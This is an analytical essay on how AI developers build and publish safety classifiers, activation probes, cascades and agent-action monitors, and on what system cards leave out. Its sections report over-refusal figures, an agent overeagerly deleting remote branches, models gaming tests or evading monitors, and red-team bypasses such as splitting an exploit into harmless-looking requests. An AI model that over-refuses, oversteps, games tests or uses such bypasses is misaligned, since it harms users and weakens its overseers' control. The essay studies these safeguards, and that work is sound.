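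An outsider working from public benchmarks could easily have chosen the wrong probe. The attention probe looks as good as the selected one on short prompts, and it was among the best when Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on public datasets, where the training and test examples come from the same source. Its weakness appears only in tests on very long prompts. Google knew to run such a test because its customers send prompts of that length, and anyone who reads the paper now knows to run one too.

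The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What the error weights reveal

A probe's threshold determines how it trades false alarms against missed attacks, so somebody has to decide how bad each one is. Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used in their combined error: 50 for the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the rate of false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

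The weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. Because attacks are rare, this still makes one missed attack much worse than one false alarm. Take the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. An extra percentage point of false alarms means about a million more wrongly flagged conversations, and ten extra points of missed attacks means 100 more missed attacks. The weights treat these as equally bad, so one missed attack is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. If 8% of conversations were harmful, one missed attack would be only slightly worse than one false alarm. A reader who doesn't know how common attacks are therefore can't work out from the weights how bad Google considers a missed attack compared with a false alarm.

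The low weight on security questions is easier to interpret, because Kramár and colleagues write that wrongly flagging such a question occasionally is acceptable, while ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about security and 11.5% of longer conversations about it. A company that sells Gemini to security firms might choose a different weight. The weight of 2 affected only the ranking of the finished probes. It did not influence the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained no security questions.

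In an appendix, the team explains that it first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many, and raised the weight to 5. It reports results for both weights. For the selected probe, the change raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and reduced missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. Reading this is much like hearing a mentor choose between two monitors. At that rate, the team would accept one more percentage point of false alarms to avoid about 17 points of missed attacks.

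The weights may not be the ones Google uses in production. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, the probe would flag about 700,000 of the 100 million hypothetical conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Google could hardly shut down that many conversations, so unless real attacks are far more common than in the example, its production threshold must be stricter or a flag must lead to a milder response.

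### Sending the doubtful cases to a larger model

One milder response is to have a language model check the prompt too. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe scores every prompt. Prompts that score below a lower threshold go through, and the system flags those that score above an upper one. The language model reads only the prompts that score in between and decides whether to flag them.

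The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cascade's cost is roughly proportional to the share of prompts it passes on to the language model. Passing on 8% costs about a twelfth as much as having the language model read everything. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this setting had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also say that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which implies passing on only about 2%. The two figures describe different settings, so a reader who combined them would underestimate the cost of the lowest error by a factor of about four.

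Whether a company uses the cascade could depend on this difference. If the second model costs as much to run as the first, passing on 2% of prompts raises the cost of serving by 2%, and passing on 8% raises it by 8%. The 5% budget taken earlier from the BlueHat Prize would cover the 2% increase but not the 8% one.

A cheap probe can improve on a capable language model because the two make different mistakes. When the probe is very confident, it is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, so past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model makes the results worse. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a higher error at every level of cost.

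An appendix explains how to choose the two thresholds. The developer first sends every labelled prompt to the language model, then hands prompts over to the probe a few at a time. At each step, the probe either passes the lowest-scoring remaining prompts or flags the highest-scoring ones, whichever adds less error per call saved. Each step gives the lowest error achievable with that number of calls. For a number of calls between two steps, the developer can alternate at random between their thresholds. An outsider can run this procedure on an ordinary computer with her own probe and prompts.

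She can't use it to predict Google's bill. More than a third of the test prompts listed in the appendix are attacks, whereas nearly all live traffic is harmless. The bill depends on the share of live prompts that fall between the thresholds, which Google doesn't publish. The error bars in the cascade results also overlap at most settings, so the order of the closest competitors could be due to chance.

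### Checking the arithmetic

An outsider who wants to reuse the combined error should first check that she can reproduce it. The selected probe has nine published error rates, two for ordinary traffic, two for harmless security questions and five for attacks. Applying the weights to them as the paper's equation instructs gives

(50 × (0.7 + 1.23) + 2 × (6.71 + 11.48) + 5 × (8.58 + 3.03 + 26.25 + 2.41 + 42.46)) / 129 ≈ 4.2%

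where 129 is the sum of the nine weights. Kramár and colleagues report 2.64%. Nothing in the main text or the appendices explains the gap, and the earlier weighting, with 1 for missed attacks, gives about 2.0%.

The published results do contain the answer. If one first averages the error rates within each of the three groups, and then applies the weights to the three averages, the calculation becomes

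(50 × 0.965 + 2 × 9.095 + 5 × 16.546) / 57 ≈ 2.62%

and rounding in the published rates can account for the remaining difference. The same method reproduces the reported error of all 16 classifiers in the main results, and of all 15 in the appendix that uses the earlier weights. The team almost certainly calculated its error this way.

The choice matters because there are five sets of attacks and only two of ordinary traffic. Under the published equation, an extra point of false alarms on one set of traffic counts as much as ten extra points of misses on one set of attacks. Under the method that fits the results, it counts as much as 25. Somebody who ranked the probes by the equation would therefore penalize missed attacks much more heavily than the team did. This is a good example of Collins's mismatched salience, since the person who wrote the code knew that it averaged within groups and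 probably never thought to mention it. One sentence in the paper would have explained the averaging, though a patient reader can work it out from the results.

Readers can also work out from the percentages how small some of the tests were. Every false positive rate for the longer security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so there were probably 61 conversations. The selected probe wrongly flagged seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro eight, which is no real difference. The results on long attacks, except those for the probe trained on long prompts, are consistent with a test of 231 prompts. On that count, the averaging probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe seven, differences too large to attribute to luck. However, an appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, and 436 after the team removed those that matched its training data, but no set of 231.

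Other mistakes could mislead a reader. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too many long prompts, but in their results it flagged no harmless ones and missed most of the attacks. They say in one place that the setting with the lowest error passes on 8% of prompts, and in another that it passes on about 3%. They say they trained on harmless security questions, but their breakdown of the training data doesn't list any.

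They are more careful about a weak point in their comparison. On the public datasets, their linear probe did much worse than a simple linear method from earlier work, probably because they had tuned their training for larger probes. Linear probes may therefore work better on short prompts than the main results suggest, though better training wouldn't remove the division by n.

### What a reader can reuse

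| Part of the system | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Formulas, choice of layer, size of the network, width of the window, training settings | The trained weights |
| Threshold | The rule for choosing it | The value used in production |
| Data | The kinds of prompt and, for most of them, how many | The prompts themselves, including user traffic |
| Language-model classifier | Which Gemini models the team tried, and how much the wording of the instructions mattered | The instructions |
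| Cascade | The procedure for setting both thresholds | The share of live traffic passed on |
| Serving | A way to update an attention probe as each token arrives, without storing earlier ones | The delay it adds, how the serving code supplies the model's states, what happens after a flag |

People at Anthropic have already tested whether the published description is enough to build from. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the selected Gemini probe on the open models Llama, Qwen and Gemma in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Three of the six researchers were Anthropic fellows and the other three worked at the company. They followed the best configuration Google had reported, including the 100 units in the small neural network, and got a working detector.

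Google's design was a worse detector for their purposes than a simpler window probe that Anthropic had developed for its own classifiers. They scored each probe on how well it separated harmful from harmless conversations at low false positive rates, with 100% as a perfect score. On questions about chemical weapons, Google's design scored 70.1% on Llama and Anthropic's probe scored 78.9%. Anthropic's probe also scored higher on Qwen and Gemma, by smaller margins.

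In the biology tests on Llama, the rebuilt probe scored 93.4% when the harmless examples were ordinary chats. But it scored only 19.6% when He and colleagues tested it on conversations that were all about biology, some harmful and some not. An older, simpler design scored 53.5% on the same conversations. A reader could learn from Google's paper how to build the probe, but not whether it would work on the conversations she cared about.

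The comparison isn't quite fair to Google. He and colleagues read states from every layer instead of one in the middle, and they reported averages over repeated runs. The Gemini team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. He and colleagues were also promoting their own new design, which built on Anthropic's. But anyone who adapts a published method to a new model will change a few things, so their experience is probably typical.

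### What Google kept, and what may be hard to write down

Google has good reason to withhold the live threshold, the language model's instructions and its users' traffic, but outsiders may lose less from this secrecy than it seems, because a threshold suits one model and one kind of traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes on four families of open models and found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a similar drift when a developer updates the model. The probe can still rank prompts correctly, but its old threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate. An outsider who obtained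 Google's threshold would therefore still have to set a new one for her own model and traffic.

Seeing the hidden instructions may not help an outsider much either. The team wrote eight alternatives to the original, and each one reduced either false alarms or missed attacks but increased the other by about as much. An outsider who wrote her own instructions might well end up with a similar trade-off, though unlike the team, she wouldn't have the original to learn from.

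The larger omission is Nanda's fourth test, how hard the method is to implement. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 other people by name for helping to add probes to production Gemini, about twice as many as wrote the paper. They also thank the people who built their tools, including Vikrant Varma, whose appeal for fast engineers Nanda had relayed. But they don't explain how the engineers obtained states from the middle of a model whose code merges steps for speed, which teams had to agree, or how long it took. Probing should be easier to get accepted than steering, because a probe only reads the model's states, so a faulty one can't corrupt the reply. A reader has to guess how much easier, and whether the missing details are secret, tacit or just unmentioned.

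Some of this knowledge does look tacit. The team gives no rule for deciding that missing 16.7% of short attacks was too much but a 0.7% false alarm rate was tolerable. They looked at the results and changed the weight. They explain the general direction by saying that attacks are rare and ordinary users matter most, but the same reason would have supported a weight of 3 or 8.

The search for better probe designs also required judgement, even though it was automated. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and found one about as good as the selected probe. Much of the trouble came from the scoring. Some designs scored well only because of lucky random starting points, and in related work the system found a way to earn points without doing the task. Kramár and colleagues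 recommend starting with a small run, checking measurements that the system isn't trying to improve, and fixing the scoring before a larger run. This advice is useful, but a newcomer can't learn from it which odd result should worry her.

They partly follow Collins's suggestion by reporting things that didn't work. Besides the abandoned weight and the eight sets of instructions, they mention a scoring rule with hard cut-offs that they found too confusing, and an elaborate automated tester that did no better than a simple one. An outsider can avoid repeating those attempts. There is no similar record of what the 15 engineers tried before the probe ran in production.

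## How quickly the answer changes: safety classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Even a full record of that engineering work would help outsiders only while it stayed accurate. If the set of deployable methods changes faster than developers publish, someone who reads everything will still design for an outdated product, and regular contact with a developer will help more than any paper. Anthropic's safety classifiers are a good test of whether this happens, because the company has published figures for them repeatedly since early 2025.

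### The same numbers, judged twice

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers, after the list of rules, or constitution, that it uses to train them. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as the model wrote it, so it could stop the reply partway.

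Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype against people who tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and Anthropic conceded in its post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

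The team then described harmless topics in much more detail, reset the thresholds, varied the training data more and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Refusals fell to about 1.74% with rules covering the same kinds of weapon. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 extra in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

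Sharma and colleagues concluded that this version was viable to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cited the same refusal and compute figures and wrote that these had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Sharma was the first author of the earlier paper and wrote most of the later one. By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers could compare the system with one that used much less compute.

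### Where the savings came from

The new system began with a more expensive one. Judging a reply without seeing the request had proved to be a weakness, so the team built an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. It cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers. To bring the cost down, they put a smaller classifier in front of it as the first stage of a cascade. They then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe that reads Claude's internal states at every layer. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those conversations the system combines both verdicts:

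final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The two tend to make different mistakes, as in the Gemini cascade. In December 2025 the team ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
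| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to their rebuilt version of the original design. Dividing the 2025 paper's 23.7% overhead by either number would be wrong, because overhead is a share of the guarded model's compute and the guarded models differ between the two papers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

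The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, which comes from comparing 0.05% with the questionable 0.38%. In the table, where the team measured all four systems on live traffic, refusals fell by only about a third from the original design. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade before it but cost an eighth as much, and that fall in cost is the firm result. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weak. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up fewer than two serious weaknesses, so finding one proves little.

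An outsider could have worked out part of that fall. In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so the cascade should have cost about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, as much as running the large one on all traffic. The actual cost fell to less than 19%. Most of the remaining saving came from newer underlying models and a faster serving pipeline, which cut the cost of running the large classifier alone to a third. Cunningham and colleagues mention the pipeline improvements but don't describe them.

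The paper came out within weeks of the live test. But the exchange classifier and the first cascade had already run in production, so an outsider who relied on Anthropic's two papers would have learned about both only after the company had something better. She could have guessed the general direction sooner, because the idea of a cascade was public before Anthropic published its running costs. OpenAI had described a fast topic filter followed by a slower classifier in 2025, and academics had published work on probes in cascades. Google's Gemini team arrived at a similar arrangement independently.

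### When more false alarms became acceptable

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it described as "stricter than would be ideal". They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas in January a refusal rate of 0.05% might have looked like the new standard. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered far more topics, including much of cybersecurity and nearly all of biology. A journalist at Understanding AI set off the classifiers by asking the model "What is protein?", as he recounts in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

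Anthropic accepted so many false alarms partly because Fable 5 was more dangerous than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Each false alarm also did less damage because the flagged request went to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. This supports the view that willingness to accept drawbacks matters more than knowledge. Someone who had memorised the 0.05% figure would have ruled out the classifiers that let Anthropic release the model.

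The balance then kept moving:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, with interventions in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | It returns after a suspension under US export controls, with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | A rewritten constitution and retraining cut biology interventions by about 85% |
| 1 September | Some users can expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
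| 10 November | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 |

The July change came after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and acknowledges that it has a downside for ordinary programmers. The September figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the November one from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. Any statement about how often Fable interrupted harmless work therefore stayed accurate for three to ten weeks.

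Anthropic's own staff misjudged what users would accept. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that would quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier AI models. Researchers and developers objected within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported, and by the next evening Anthropic had promised to tell users when it switched them to a weaker model. Working inside the company didn't help whoever approved the original plan predict this reaction, but talking to a few outside researchers might have.

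### Letting a classifier approve an agent's actions

For coding agents, the fastest change was in how much a company would let software do without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention after a while. Some users turned the requests off.

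Auto mode, which Anthropic first offered as a research preview in March 2026, replaces most of these approvals with automatic checks. The agent can freely read files and edit the project it is working on. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier built on a Claude model. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action at length before giving a final answer.

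| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The classifier missed 17% of such actions, but with only 52 examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

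They accepted the miss rate because of what users would otherwise do. Auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had switched off all approvals, though they wrote that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action carefully.

They accepted the false alarms because they had limited the disruption each one caused. If the agent takes 200 actions that need checking, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, there is a 55% chance of at least one. Ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. Instead, the system tells the agent that the action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

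The engineers also described alternatives that did worse. When the classifier saw the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, it was worse at catching overeager behaviour. When it saw only the actions, it caught the most overeager behaviour but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. An outsider building a similar monitor can skip both experiments, or at least know what to look for when repeating them.

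Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, at some point, saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful than real developers because they weren't working on their own code, but real users were by then approving 97% of requests.

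The classifier had improved too. Apollo Research, a safety organisation outside Anthropic, attacked it for two weeks, and the fixes that followed cut its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. But the study of human reviewers probably did more to change the argument. In March, the engineers had compared auto mode with a careful reviewer and judged it worse, but by August they had evidence that the typical reviewer wasn't careful. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

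In March, an outsider could have read that auto mode was a research preview and concluded that companies wouldn't yet let a classifier replace human approval by default. By August, that conclusion would have been wrong. Anthropic's March advice that users keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves still held, and it appeared in both posts.

### What a text can carry for years

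Block rates, thresholds, computing costs and the list of things an agent may do unsupervised all went out of date within months, sometimes weeks, but the reasons behind them lasted. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that a practical safeguard must add little cost or delay, let replies start promptly and appear as the model writes them, and rarely block legitimate users. Those requirements still explain why Anthropic moved to probes and cascades a year later. Microsoft had asked much the same of Windows defences in 2011.

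Fable 5 is the hardest case for this claim, because Anthropic knowingly blocked a great deal of harmless use. But the requirement still applied. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions, and Anthropic has been reducing them since launch. A company can block this much harmless use for a while if the danger is great enough and blocked users still get a decent answer.

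Designs seem to last longer than numbers but not as long as requirements. Anthropic replaced its separate request and reply classifiers within about a year. The cascade has lasted better so far. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that checks every request to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and passes suspicious ones to a second stage. Auto mode uses the same idea, a quick check followed by a slow one, for a quite different job.

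Test procedures can also remain useful after their results are out of date. When Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Cunningham and colleagues mostly aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The limit became much stricter in a year, but an outsider could have kept using the same data.

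WildChat was also a fair substitute for private traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first three systems in their comparison to a refusal rate of about 0.1% on WildChat, and those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live requests. A researcher without access to Anthropic's traffic could have predicted those rates to within a factor of three. This helps the fellows who can't get realistic data, at least if they work on weapons classifiers for chatbots. They couldn't have used a collection of chats to predict how often Fable 5 would interrupt a long coding session.

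An outsider depends on the developer to keep publishing current numbers. Anthropic publishes them quickly, but mostly as percentage changes. A reader who knows that Fable 5.2 blocks 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 can't work out 5.2's block rate without knowing 5.1's.

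## What system cards leave out, and whether it is secret or tacit

The system card is the obvious place to look for a missing block rate. Cards can run to more than 200 pages, so they ought to contain a lot of deployability knowledge if developers find it easy to write down and are willing to share it. If they don't, the reason matters, because a developer could publish a figure it has withheld, or be required to by law, but it couldn't publish a judgement that its engineers can't put into words.

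### Two cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released models with strong hacking abilities two days apart in September 2026. The table compares the safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the cybersecurity sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in use | Refusal training, activation classifiers, a topic filter followed by a reasoning model, a monitor for unauthorised actions, account bans, wider access for vetted users | An activation probe followed by a language-model classifier; flagged requests usually go to an older model |
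| False positives | Refuses 4.7% of harmless requests in an outside biosecurity test | Charts of block rates on samples of security work |
| Running cost | "Significant compute cost" for the monitor of unauthorised actions | No figure |
| Methods tried and dropped | None named | None named |
| Reasons | Why some interfaces limit monitoring; why activation classifiers need separate tuning for each model | Why it blocks bug-hunting in compiled programs but allows it in source code; why it keeps a wide safety margin |

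Test results take up more room than engineering. Anthropic devotes about one page to how Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work and seven to how they performed in tests. Another 40 pages cover the model's general capabilities.

But the engineering reasons OpenAI does give are useful. Its new monitor reads an agent's chain of thought and actions as the agent works, and can pause the conversation if the agent seems to be doing something the user didn't authorise. OpenAI doesn't run this monitor on one of its programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. Some requests through another interface carry no identifier linking them to the rest of the conversation, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. An outsider designing a monitor that needs the whole conversation now knows that it won't be available for some customers. In a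 few sentences, OpenAI explained part of implementation, the hardest of Nanda's four tests to study from outside.

OpenAI also describes a way to make false alarms less disruptive. When an activation classifier detects signs that a reply is about to turn harmful, the system pauses the text going to the user while a second check runs. If the alarm was false, the reply resumes after a short delay.

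The figures for false positives are easier to misread. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of the sensitive but harmless requests it tested through the API, and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai. But it ran those tests without the classifiers it adds in production. In the same tests, the earlier Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai, yet its safeguards intervened in up to 5% of real sessions at launch. Some of those interventions were justified, but the refusal rate is still a poor estimate of the product's false positive rate.

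OpenAI tested its misuse monitors on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic and conversations that its investigators wanted them to catch. Such a test can show whether a monitor has improved, but not how many of 100 million ordinary conversations it would flag.

The outside test is more informative. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI released the model, so it evidently accepted an extra percentage point of wrongful refusals for about every 4.5 points gained in correct ones.

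Anthropic's figures show a similar trade-off. The instructions that Fable 5.1 receives on Claude.ai cut its harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% of a set of harmful requests, in exchange for that 0.34% of wrongful refusals. That is a drop of about 14 percentage points in harmful replies for each point of wrongful refusals. The two companies' ratios come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI is more tolerant of false alarms. But anyone can collect more of these ratios as new system cards appear and learn which trade-offs developers accept.

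OpenAI also measured how much its cyber safeguards hinder legitimate defenders, who often write a small working attack to confirm that a bug is real. Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access, but 92% with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. A safeguard that one group of customers would find intolerable may therefore be deployable if the company can identify and exempt that group.

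Outsiders can work out some of what a developer doesn't publish. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, on a test of AI agents Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, 17.6% of those that its safeguards passed to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If x is the share of tasks passed on, then

22.8(1 − x) + 17.6x = 22.0

and x is about 0.15. So the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, though the calculation can't show how many of those were harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more direct approach, which is to put ordinary academic questions to the model and count how many it blocks. It comes with a warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results are a snapshot.

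Google spreads its information over several documents. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, mentions that the company has recently strengthened its protections against severe risks, and refers readers to an earlier card for more about the model's limitations. In 2025 Google told Fortune that it would release a fuller safety report once per model family. It published the detailed account of its activation probes in a separate research paper.

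### The missing failures

It matters more that system cards leave out abandoned methods than that they leave out numbers, because knowing what is deployable largely means knowing what has failed and why. A researcher can learn from OpenAI's list that a topic filter followed by a reasoning model is deployable, but the list doesn't help her decide whether to work on steering. OpenAI may have found steering too slow, found that it damaged ordinary answers, or never tried it. She should probably choose another project in the first two cases, but she may have found a gap in the third.

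OpenAI can write about failure, because it has explained what went wrong with some of its tests. It retired one in which the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one would bind, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI retired another test because a computer program's predictions served as the right answers, so a model could score well by copying the program's mistakes.

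Both explanations could save another test designer from the same error. A paragraph of the same length could explain why a monitor was too slow to use.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 mentions an abandoned safeguard, the short-lived one against people developing frontier models. It appears there because a previous version of the card had described it, and Anthropic needed to correct that description. Readers never hear of methods that engineers reject before launch, because no description of them has been published.

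### Why developers leave things out

OpenAI says it left some details out of its safeguards section, which is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, because they weren't suitable for disclosure. These included information that might help attackers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) agree in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that describing specific monitors and classifiers could expose their weaknesses. They see less danger in describing how a developer trains a model to behave well.

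Some omitted details are also more dangerous to publish than others. An attacker gains little from learning what a monitor costs to run or that a company rejected a method because it annoyed users. But if he learns that the company rejected the method because attackers could beat it, he might try the same attack on another company that still uses it, so publishing that kind of failure calls for some caution.

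Developers don't always apply that caution to their test results. Anthropic describes how testers at Trajectory Labs split the work of exploiting a known bug into requests that each looked defensive or educational, then used a weaker model to assemble the pieces into a working attack. Anthropic judged this safe to publish, and an explanation of why an earlier classifier blocked too many programmers would surely be safer.

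Commercial rivalry better explains why system cards leave out failures. A competitor could save months by learning which safeguards a company had tried without success, and outside safety researchers want the same information. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the tightening of publication rules at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI to around 2022, when they began to commercialise their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also describes companies keeping more of their findings internal, and outsiders lacking the usage logs, incident reports and internal measurements they would need to check a safety claim. But rivalry is a weak reason to withhold a monitor's overhead, since Anthropic published a figure of roughly 1% for its classifiers in January.

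Publication review may do more damage than either, because it can stop people from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said, since nobody wants to spend months on work that the company won't clear.

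Researchers might avoid a careful count of the harmless requests that a popular product refuses if they expect the company to suppress the result. A company can publish a suppressed result years later, but if nobody did the study, neither insiders nor outsiders know the answer, and disclosure rules won't produce it.

This is one anonymous person's recollection, and he was describing papers and blog posts, not system cards. OpenAI does publish some unwelcome results. In the Astra card, it reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

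Some people don't have time to write. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel that "We can't be standing around writing." David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues, including that they were too busy and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People in that position gain little by writing for strangers, and economists attribute a great deal of unwritten knowledge to the same cause.

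### Telling the secret from the tacit

Most of what the cards leave out is plainly not tacit. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is a written document, so anything the company cut from it is written knowledge that it is withholding. OpenAI must also know at least roughly how much compute its monitor uses, since it calls the amount significant.

Developers have also published the same kinds of information elsewhere, including which versions of auto mode's classifier did worse and which error weight the Gemini team abandoned. Engineers who can describe the failures behind one safeguard can probably describe those behind others.

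Even the internal report may contain little about failed methods, though. OpenAI's leaders used it to decide whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and they could decide that without knowing which methods had failed. That information may exist only in old messages and people's memories, in which case someone would have to collect it before the company could disclose it.

The best candidate for tacit knowledge is the judgement behind vague words. OpenAI says it set conservative thresholds for its new monitor. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. If both companies published their thresholds, readers would learn what they chose this time, but not how they would choose for a stronger model with different customers. The people who set the thresholds may have a rule they could write down, or they may look at the results and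 argue until they agree, much as the Gemini team seems to have done for its error weight.

The prediction experiment proposed earlier, in which insiders and outsiders guess which methods a developer will adopt, could separate secret knowledge from tacit knowledge if it also included outsiders who had read the developer's confidential documents, including any records of rejected methods. If insiders predicted 80% of the decisions correctly, outsiders with only public documents 60%, and outsiders with the confidential ones 75%, then three-quarters of the insiders' advantage would come from documents that the company could release.

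The last five points might reflect tacit knowledge or knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. To find out which, the third group could question the insiders and then predict a fresh set of decisions. Any remaining gap would be a fair estimate of what neither documents nor interviews can convey.

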